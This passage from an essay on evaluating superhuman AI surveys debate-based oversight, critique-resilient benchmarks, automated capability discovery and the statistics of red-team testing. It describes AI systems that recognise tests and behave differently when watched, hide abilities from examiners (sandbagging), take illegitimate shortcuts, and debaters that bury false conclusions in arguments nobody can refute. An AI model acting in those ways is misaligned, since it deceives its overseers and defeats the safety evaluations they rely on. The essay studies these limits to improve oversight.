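AI judges may also become less independent as they become more capable, which is when experts most need to rely on them. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. These models are now old, but the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured in 2026 fits the trend.

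### Settling one narrow dispute

The main reply is that a judge may not have to assess a whole answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue over a question, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, until they reach a point that a person can decide.

Suppose system A states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and system B says the figure is wrong. A must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to A's total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and B identifies which. A splits that half again, and so on. After about 40 rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch an error in a count of more than 37 billion primes by doing some addition and one easy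 check.

Irving and colleagues compare debate between AI systems to a game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two champions finish the game from there, the novice can count the score.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested in each setting. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE, the same large class that a verifier can check by questioning a single prover.

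That result left two gaps. An honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computing to defend a true answer, and many questions depend on human judgment as well as calculation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address both in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They note that the classic theorems about a single prover fail once a calculation can consult a "black box" such as a person's opinion, and show that making two provers compete restores much of what was lost. The honest side then needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with no such limit, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the work is. A person checking a contract drafted by AI might have to judge only a handful of sentences, whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

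Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the system must set out its reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time and care. The method therefore deals with work that is too long for people to check, but not with work whose individual steps are too difficult for them.

### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues turned this idea into an exam, which they call Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. It has no answer key, and AI models write the questions:

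1. A model writes a question on a given branch of mathematics, along with its own answer.
2. Every other model may attack that answer or argue that the question is badly posed. If a single attack succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. The other models answer the questions that remain.
4. The author accepts each answer or alleges a specific error, with evidence such as a counterexample. It may also object that an answer is too obscure to check.
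5. The two models can debate the allegation for up to five turns each.
6. The models not involved in the dispute vote on it. If they are not unanimous, a person rules on that one allegation.

An answer counts as correct if no critic from a stated group makes an allegation that a stated judge upholds within a stated limit on effort. This definition meets Murty and colleagues' demand for an explicit evaluator, but it makes correctness provisional, because an answer that survives today's critics may not survive better ones. Marro and colleagues suggest rerunning the old questions as stronger critics appear.

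They turn the results into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, the family to which Elo ratings belong. The chance that an answer survives is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

where β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's usual ones. If β equals α + δ, the chance is 50%. If β is higher by 2, it is 88%.

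Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 branches of mathematics. The four strongest wrote a valid question for every branch, while GPT-3.5 did so for only eight. This produced 1,897 pairings of a question with a model that had to answer it. The AI judges upheld 566 allegations of error, rejected 10 and split on 44, so people had to rule on only about 2% of the pairings. The four strongest models formed a group at the top, and the models' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions. Scores from one part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes in the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

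Marro and colleagues could not test superhuman systems, so they used weak models as a stand-in for outmatched people. The ranking hardly changed when a weak model replaced the human adjudicators, but it could not have changed much because people had decided only 44 outcomes.

They also report that GPT-3.5 answered 16% of questions correctly, yet agreed with a much stronger model about 95% of the criticisms. This is limited evidence that weak judges can settle disputes between strong systems. The published scores imply that the models correctly rejected almost no criticisms, so a judge who upheld every criticism would have done about as well. A better test would include many plausible but false criticisms.

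The exam can also miss errors that no critic notices. Marro and colleagues looked for these by comparing surviving answers to the same question, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right. They found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs, and in at most 0.4% of pairs from the four strongest models. These low rates suggest that careless mistakes are rare, but the check would miss a misconception shared by strong models, because their wrong answers would agree.

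A system far ahead of all its critics would probably still rank first, but its score would not show how many of the answers they failed to refute contained errors that only a better mathematician could have found.

### How well weak judges do in practice

In experiments, debate helps weak judges less than the theory would suggest.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths debate and judge one another. They rated each model's general ability by people's votes on its answers. Encouragingly, on their main set of questions, better models made better judges but not noticeably better deceivers. However, they estimate that if the debaters lead the judge by 400 rating points, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. That estimate assumes the best number of intermediate steps, in which each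 model oversees a somewhat stronger one.

A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

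In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less of the work after receiving criticism, which it summarised as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. An examiner could test for both conditions beforehand, but only on problems with known answers.

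People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken view. Reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one side did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

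People did improve, but guessing would have scored 50%, and with about 100 people per experiment, chance could explain the difference between 50% and 57.6%. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%, but was still wrong about a third of the time. An examiner would not want to rely on such verdicts to certify that a system has or lacks a dangerous capability.

Unlike the argument about primes, these debates did not have to end in a fact that the judge could check. A judge who only weighs speeches is vulnerable to the persuasive skill that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, so a better debater may win with a worse case.

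Most of these experiments also used models not trained to debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that the theory predicts accurate verdicts only after training is complete. Training might therefore improve the results, but it could also teach debaters to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which both happened.

### Criticism that people can check for themselves

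AI criticism can be useful without anyone having to trust the AI. One example is the criticism of Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, readers took about eight hours to report problems that AI models had helped them find.

To be useful, an AI's report of a gap in a proof has to say which step fails and why. A number theorist can then read that step and judge whether the gap is real, even if the AI is unreliable in general or dishonest. Checking one step is also far quicker than reading 940 pages.

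No one had yet confirmed the reported errors, and AI critics sometimes invent problems. A false alarm wastes a specialist's time, but the specialist can recognise it as false.

If the models had found no error, people would have had to trust them much more, because the proof might have been sound, the models might have been too weak to find an error, or they might have found one and not reported it. An AI's criticism can refute a claim that a system has solved a problem, but people need further evidence about the AI before its approval can establish such a claim.

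Masullo's draft was also an easier case than an exam for AI systems would be, because a person wrote it. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that models checking another model's proof may share that model's blind spots.

### Errors that leave no short trace

Marro and colleagues limit their method to fields in which a wrong answer contains an error that can be demonstrated from a short extract. Even in mathematics, some wrong arguments contain no such error.

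*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments that both debaters know to be flawed, although neither can find the flaw. Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048, which nobody has factored, is prime. The debater could divide the possible factors into ranges and, for each range, assert that it contains no factor. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, so at least one assertion must be false. But to identify it, the opponent would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and nobody does. Here the quick test is enough to reject the claim, but most questions have no such test, and a dishonest debater could hide a false conclusion behind an argument in which nobody can locate the error.

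The paper proposes a form of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. This is a theoretical remedy for disputes that the debaters can break into well-defined parts.

Outside mathematics, the judge may be unable to see an error even when a critic points to it. An AI critic could circle the cancer on Manheim's scan, and the radiologist would still see healthy tissue.

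In strategy or philosophy, an AI critic may be unable to point to an error that the judge can check. If a plan to enter a new market gives the wrong population for a city, anyone can look up the right figure. But if the plan fails because it misjudges how competitors will respond, the critic can only offer another opinion about their response, and the judge must again decide which expert to believe.

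An argument can also reach a wrong conclusion even when every step looks sound. Suppose a historical or strategic argument depends on 100 independent judgments, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is about 37%. A critic who challenged any one judgment would probably lose, and the argument could survive every challenge even though it is more likely than not to contain a mistake.

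## Capabilities that nobody thought to test for

In every test described so far, the evaluators had already chosen what to test, whether chess, policy proposals or physics calculations, and the hard part was judging the answers. But an AI system may also have abilities that no evaluator has thought to test, and better ways of judging answers won't reveal those.

Evaluators can fail to test for a capability because nobody thought of it, even when the system is quite weak. The radiologist who sees no cancer on Manheim's scan has a different problem, because he has asked the right question but cannot recognise the right answer. People trying out language models found that some could not count the r's in "strawberry" or tell whether 0.9 or 0.11 is bigger, which a child could have tested and marked. Failing to ask is also easier to fix, because once one person thinks of a test, everyone can run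 it.

Which abilities a set of tests covers depends on who writes it. An organisation with no chemists will probably write few good chemistry questions. Sometimes evaluators can imagine an ability but lack the skill or equipment to test for it. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses the phrase "unknown unknowns" for whatever benchmark writers do not think to include. If evaluators never tested an ability, they have no lower bound on it and no grounds for claiming that the system lacks it.

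### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, Geller reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

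On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

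The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Their statement also does not specify whether they found the same weaknesses, how serious the weaknesses are, or how much of the work the models did. The weaknesses could be real even if nobody has cracked modern encryption. For example, a new method that cut the time needed to break a code from a trillion years to a billion would be a real discovery, but it would still be too slow to use.

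Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the finding two days before the companies' statement. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the algorithms were currently in use but would not identify them, and referred questions about who made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

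The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report how anyone checked it. The discovery has been verified a second time only if British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves instead of relying on American experts.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on statements from two companies and two governments, plus some evidence from the companies' behaviour. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This is expensive, and they would be unlikely to do it if they didn't believe the weaknesses were real. The weaknesses therefore probably exist, but outsiders still know little about how good the models are at cryptography.

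Earlier results were easier to check because Anthropic published them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two from July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the HAWK attack is easier to verify than the AES result. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A Lean proof can help verify such results, but experts often still have to check its formal statement.

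The companies could demonstrate a practical attack without revealing how it works. An outsider could create a secret key and ask them to recover it, as in the factoring test with secret primes. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak. The test also would not work if the attack were still too slow to carry out. In that case, someone would have to read the written analysis of the weakness.

People had already thought of cryptography as an ability models might have. The companies say they deliberately test for it before release, and experts could evidently recognise the discovery once they saw it. But few evaluators could have set a test for such discoveries, which would have required access to unreleased models, a sense of which algorithms were worth attacking, and enough knowledge to tell a real weakness from a known or useless one. An evaluator without that knowledge might have given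 the same models textbook code-breaking exercises, seen them get full marks, and learned nothing about whether they could find new weaknesses.

Cryptographers also have a problem with test coverage. Anthropic and OpenAI note that people come to trust a cryptographic system when it survives repeated attempts to break it. These systems had survived every publicly known attempt even though the weaknesses were already there.

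### AI models that invent tests for other models

One way to widen coverage is to have an AI model think of the tests. In the method that Lu and colleagues call Automated Capability Discovery, one model acts as a "scientist" and examines a "subject", which may be another model or a copy of itself. The scientist repeats four steps:

1. It looks at a random sample of the tasks found so far.
2. It proposes a new kind of task, writes it as a computer program with instructions and a way of scoring answers, and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
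3. It compares the proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. It gives the task to the subject several times and records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or a failure if it consistently fails.

A program marks tasks that have a single correct answer, and an AI judge marks the rest.

Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent tasks and attempt them itself over 5,000 rounds. This produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from logic puzzles to legal questions, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue variant of a famous logic riddle, and the researchers could not find that variant online. It also failed some trivial tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement.

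The researchers then asked people in an online survey to check the results. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated marks mostly agreed with theirs, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.86, but were slightly too high. Agreement was lower on tasks that participants rated very difficult. The survey cannot show whether the participants or the automated marks were wrong on those tasks, which may have been too hard for the participants as well.

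Even the showcase examples need checking. Lu and colleagues present one of GPT-4o's answers as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task was to identify an object from its front, side and top views, which together suggest a block with a pyramid on top. Read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no such object exists. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid three units high with a total height of five. A simple sketch would reveal the problem, but someone reading the automated report would see only that GPT-4o had been credited with spatial reasoning.

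The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, more than twice as many as GPT-4o found in that role. One task was to design a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Some of the difference may come from Claude applying a looser standard, because the scientist decides what counts as new. But Claude also covered areas that GPT-4o had missed, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

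An examiner who used two scientists could estimate how many abilities both had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one scientist finds 100 abilities and the other finds 80, with 40 in common. The second scientist found 40% of the first one's abilities, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the abilities, which makes about 200 in total. Together the two found 140, so about 60 are still missing. This assumes that the scientists search independently. If they tend to think of the same things, as AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, the true number missing will be higher.

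GPT-4o was still proposing new tests when the experiment stopped. About 20% of its proposals counted as new after 5,000 rounds, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. These models are now old, and a current model would probably invent harder and stranger tests.

Automated discovery can therefore find abilities that nobody had thought of, but it is less likely to find abilities that people have no concept for. The scientist learned mostly from human writing, has to describe each task in words, and needs a program or a judge that can recognise success. Lu and colleagues justify using AI judges by saying that recognising a solution is often easier than producing one, but they concede that some of Claude's more unusual tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively.

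### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Another approach is to look for knowledge inside the system and teach it to experts, who may then be able to recognise and test for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with DeepMind's chess program in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never studied human games, so it might have learned concepts that no human player has thought of.

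AlphaZero's neural network represents each position it considers as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, which they write as another list, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. To find each concept without having to name it first, they looked for the simplest v that made v · z higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the inferior lines it rejected.

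Most of the candidates were useless, already familiar or specific to one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another player could learn. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 out of every 1,000 would pass both filters.

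Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
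| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small weakness near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness let AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

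The improvement is probably real. If each puzzle were an independent trial, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and a spread that wide implies a standard error of at least 0.3.

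It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just that AlphaZero tends to play strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they had a comparison that could separate these possibilities, because it learned much less from randomly chosen positions than from positions illustrating a concept. The human experiment lacks that comparison because no grandmasters studied random positions.

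This method comes closer than automated discovery to finding abilities that people have no concept for. The researchers could only roughly describe the concepts in words, and one grandmaster called an idea "not natural". But the ideas mostly combined elements that strong players already knew. The first filter also favours ideas that a weaker player can learn from examples, so it may discard the ones furthest from human thinking.

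Chess models may use many concepts that humans have not named. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a model of grandmaster strength. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. An examiner who searched the deeper layers only for concepts with human names would miss much of what happens there. According to *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, the AI researcher Collin Burns has argued that methods that do not rely on human labels should keep working on superhuman systems.

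Schut and colleagues, however, already knew which ability to study. AlphaZero's results had shown that it was superhuman at chess, and the researchers could treat the moves chosen by its search as correct. Their method helps people understand an ability they have already found, but it would not have revealed that a system trained on a broad range of data was unexpectedly good at cryptography.

People could measure AlphaZero's strength by counting its wins, without understanding its concepts. Similarly, a system asked to recover a secret key would pass the test with any method that worked, including one that no cryptographer could explain. Testing for results greatly reduces how much evaluators have to imagine, but they still have to think of the result to test for.

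## Claims that a system cannot, or would not, do something

The claims that a system cannot hack and that it would never do harm both cover far more than the tests behind them. A developer may want to make the first claim when the system fails every hacking test, and the second when it also behaves well in every safety test.

A single observation can establish that a system can or would do something, but not that it cannot or never would:

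| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| It can break this cipher | One recovered key |
| It would cheat | One case of cheating |
| It cannot break this cipher | Failure with every prompt, tool and kind of training |
| It would never cheat | Good behaviour in every situation it could meet |

People who say that capabilities are easier to verify than motivations are often comparing "it can" with "it never would". Part of the difference they see arises because the first claim is about one case and the second is about all cases. In a couple of days, peralice showed that Fable 5.2 would take an illegitimate shortcut, but no amount of testing could have shown that it never would.

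### What a clean record shows

If a system does something harmful with probability p each time it gets the chance, the probability that it does nothing harmful in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A system with a harm rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, so 300 trials without harm give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the harm rate. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

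Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The rarer the harm, the more clean trials it takes to rule out at 95% confidence:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

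Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed are large enough for the first row, but even the largest, with 2,100 questions, is too small for the second. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Giving none on AdvBench puts an upper bound of 0.57% on a model's rate of harmful answers. At 100,000 similar requests a day, that could still mean 570 harmful answers daily.

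These figures assume the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same few prompts, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each prompt has 25 versions and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the correction for correlated AI judges applies here too and divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

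The bound also covers only situations like those in the test. If a system does harm only in situations the test left out, a clean record gives no upper bound for real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most people aren't trying to misuse a chatbot, so this comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

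Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. Guardrails mark the safe route in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets afterwards. An agent that takes the safe route when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't would pass all 1,000 tests. That result gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in layouts with guardrails, but the agent would take the shortcut in about half of the later layouts. An agent that couldn't find a safe route without guardrails would have the same test record, so the tests also wouldn't distinguish a bad aim from a missing skill.

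Skilled testers can learn more from one attempt than from thousands of prompts on a fixed list. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would elicit harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to reduce by the same factor the odds that a model's harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000.

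Testers can measure how often the campaign catches unsafe models only by trying it on models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the catch rate. A realistic trial is harder to arrange for motives. Researchers can train a model to have a harmful aim, but a model that acquired one by accident might be better at recognising tests, and the campaign would then catch it less often than the trial suggested.

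### How far elicitation can be trusted

A system may also fail a test because the examiner did not draw out its full ability. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. Barnett and Thiergart report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

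*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim means little without a description of the elicitation, since it is otherwise only a claim about one testing setup. It cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. A company that plans to let anyone download a model should finish this work before release, because it will have no control over the model afterwards.

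Training a system on the task can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has set out what has to be true before an examiner can trust the result of each kind of test:

| What the examiner does | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Asks the system to do the task | The system is not trying to mislead the examiner |
| Rewards the system for success, then tests it | The system does not avoid the attempts that would earn a reward |
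| Trains the system on good examples, then tests it on others chosen at random from the same collection | The system does not interfere with the effect of training on itself |

Hubinger thinks a system would find it very hard to violate the last condition, because it would need to predict in detail how training changes its own network. He therefore expects capability tests that train a system on examples to remain trustworthy until systems are well into the superhuman range. The exceptions he mentions are systems that can change their own weights or keep notes that commit them to a course of action. Training on examples would still invalidate a test of motives.

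*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies that training can fall short for "more boring" reasons, even when the system doesn't resist. One is that the best strategy for an AI may differ from the best one for a human. In RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. A system trained to copy people might do worse than one left to its own methods. A commenter on Hubinger's argument gave the example of the arcade game Q*bert, in which an AI once found a bug that let it score far more than it would have through ordinary play. Training on examples of good human play would not have revealed that it could do this.

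Expert examples are also expensive, and a few dozen may not be enough. If the examiner instead rewards good answers, the people or programs giving the rewards must be able to recognise good answers, which brings back the erosion argument. Redwood Research suggests that this may become a problem only when systems are highly superhuman, because a person can spend a week judging an action that took the AI five minutes. Some abilities may be hard to reach by training. For example, a future system might get better at a job over a month of doing it, even though its developers had no practical way to train it on month-long jobs.

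Researchers can test their elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then trying to recover it. Mahran describes experiments in which a few good examples often recovered the ability. But this check works only for abilities that somebody has already seen the model use, so researchers cannot build a test case for an ability that no known method brings out.

Hubinger and Redwood Research could both be right, because a system might be unable to resist training and still not show its full ability. The gap between the ability it shows and the ability it has matters most where people can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. As Barnett and Thiergart put it, "We can't train on examples we don't have." An examiner can create solved training examples for factoring, even at superhuman level, by multiplying primes, but no one could do the same for a type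 of security flaw that people have never discovered.

### A floor but no ceiling

Better elicitation cannot make up for an examiner who misses the relevant differences between answers. Mahran's bound is one-sided, since passing a test sets a minimum on what a system can tell apart but no maximum.

In a hypothetical test, an examiner has 20 worked solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either sound or flawed. The examiner reads only the final answers and sends each solution to a system. The system must return a solution that looks the same to the examiner, meaning one with the same final answer.

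A system that misreads 8 as 3 will fail because it sends the same reply to both digits, and that reply can't be right for both. A system that reads every digit correctly can pass all 20 rounds, whether or not it also notices if the reasoning is sound. If two such systems, one that notices and one that doesn't, always reply with sound reasoning and the correct digit, their replies will be identical. The examiner learns that each can tell at least ten answers apart, but cannot learn whether either can recognise bad reasoning.

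Prompting the systems harder would not change this, but adding an examiner who reads the reasoning would, because a system that notices flaws could then demonstrate it. But if that system kept sending back sound reasoning whatever it received, it would look the same as a system that cannot notice flaws. The examiner can therefore raise the lower bound on a system's ability but cannot set an upper bound.

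The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The system always gives the same reply to the same input and remembers nothing from earlier rounds.
- Everything that affects its reply counts as part of what it can perceive.
- The examiner tries every possible input, which is feasible with 20 solutions but not with a language model.
- To hide an ability perfectly, the system must know what the examiner can distinguish and be able to work out the matching reply.

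Relaxing the first assumption changes little. A system that confuses 3 with 8 and replies at random has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both. If the examiner repeats the pair ten times, the chance falls below one in a million. The last assumption matters more for judging real systems. Mahran shows that perfect concealment is possible in principle, but not that any system does it or could work out how.

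Mahran's theorem does not contradict Hubinger, because it concerns a fixed system that the examiner observes from outside. Further training changes the system, which may then reveal something it did not reveal before.

### Why the two kinds of claim might converge

Safety arguments usually need the claim that a system cannot do something or the claim that it would not, and each claim can depend on the other. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability must assume that it cooperated with the test. That is an assumption about the system's motives. If the developer doubts those motives, the upper bound on the ability becomes doubtful too.

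Claims about motives in turn depend on claims about abilities. Good behaviour in a test is much stronger evidence about real use if the system cannot tell tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between the two, which falls as the system receives less information about whether it is in a test.

How well tests can be told apart from real use limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between them. If half the cases are tests and half are real, and nobody who saw everything the system sees could classify more than 55% of them correctly, then no behaviour can be more than ten percentage points more common in tests than in real use. Otherwise, someone could guess "test" whenever that behaviour occurred and "real" when it didn't, and be right more than 55% of the time. To limit the difference to a tenth of a percentage point, the best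 guesser would have to be right no more than 50.05% of the time.

A developer could therefore support a claim that its system would not do something by showing that the system cannot recognise tests. But this requires putting an upper bound on a capability, and a superhuman system might notice signs of a test that no examiner had thought of.

The two kinds of claim can stay separate when the danger is misuse by people. The developer then only has to show that attackers could not get more out of the system than the testers did, which doesn't require finding the limit of its abilities. Redwood Research describes this as a comparison of labour and skill. A hundred full-time testers probably have more of both than all the lone terrorists likely to try. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can use versions of the model without safety training, which attackers normally cannot obtain. That advantage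 disappears if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it, and it may not be enough against a government.

No such comparison is available when the danger is a system pursuing its own aims. The system might use its abilities better than any tester could elicit them, so the developer has to establish an upper limit on everything it could do. In this case, showing that a system cannot do something comes closest to being as hard as showing that it would not.

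Developers have some evidence about a system's limits besides failed tests. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests predicting a system's abilities from its training data, its performance on other tasks and the trend across earlier systems. A score well below the prediction would be a reason to investigate further. These predictions should work best for systems that resemble their predecessors, and less well after a breakthrough.

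Carlsmith also points out that arguments from inability eventually stop working. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every cognitive task, so a developer could not truthfully claim that it lacked expert skill at hacking or persuasion. The developer might still show that it could not get past a particular defence, perhaps one built with other AI systems. But Carlsmith thinks that by then developers will probably also need a mature science of AI motivation.

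### Why a difference might last

Correct factors prove an ability however far the system surpasses its examiner, but no output can prove that a system's motives are good.

Passing safety tests may be only weak evidence that a system has no harmful hidden aim. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has such an aim. A system without one would certainly pass, and a system with one would pass 95% of the time because it usually recognises the tests. After a pass, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

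Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishability theorem describes the extreme case, in which the figure is 100% instead of 95% and a pass gives no evidence about the system's aims. The theorem assumes that the examiner observes behaviour in a finite set of situations, that the system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, and that at least two possible sets of aims lead to the same behaviour in those situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

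Any real test meets the first assumption, and the experiments with Fable 5.2 suggest that some current models meet the second. The third is only that such aims are possible, however likely or unlikely training is to produce them. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not as a proof that behavioural tests are useless.

A similar theorem would hold for abilities, because a system that can factor numbers but never does looks the same as one that can't. However, one success is enough to show that a system can factor, while no single good act can rule out a bad aim, even though a single bad act can reveal one.

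This advantage of capability claims seems likely to last, but it is less useful for safety than it sounds, because no certificate can prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

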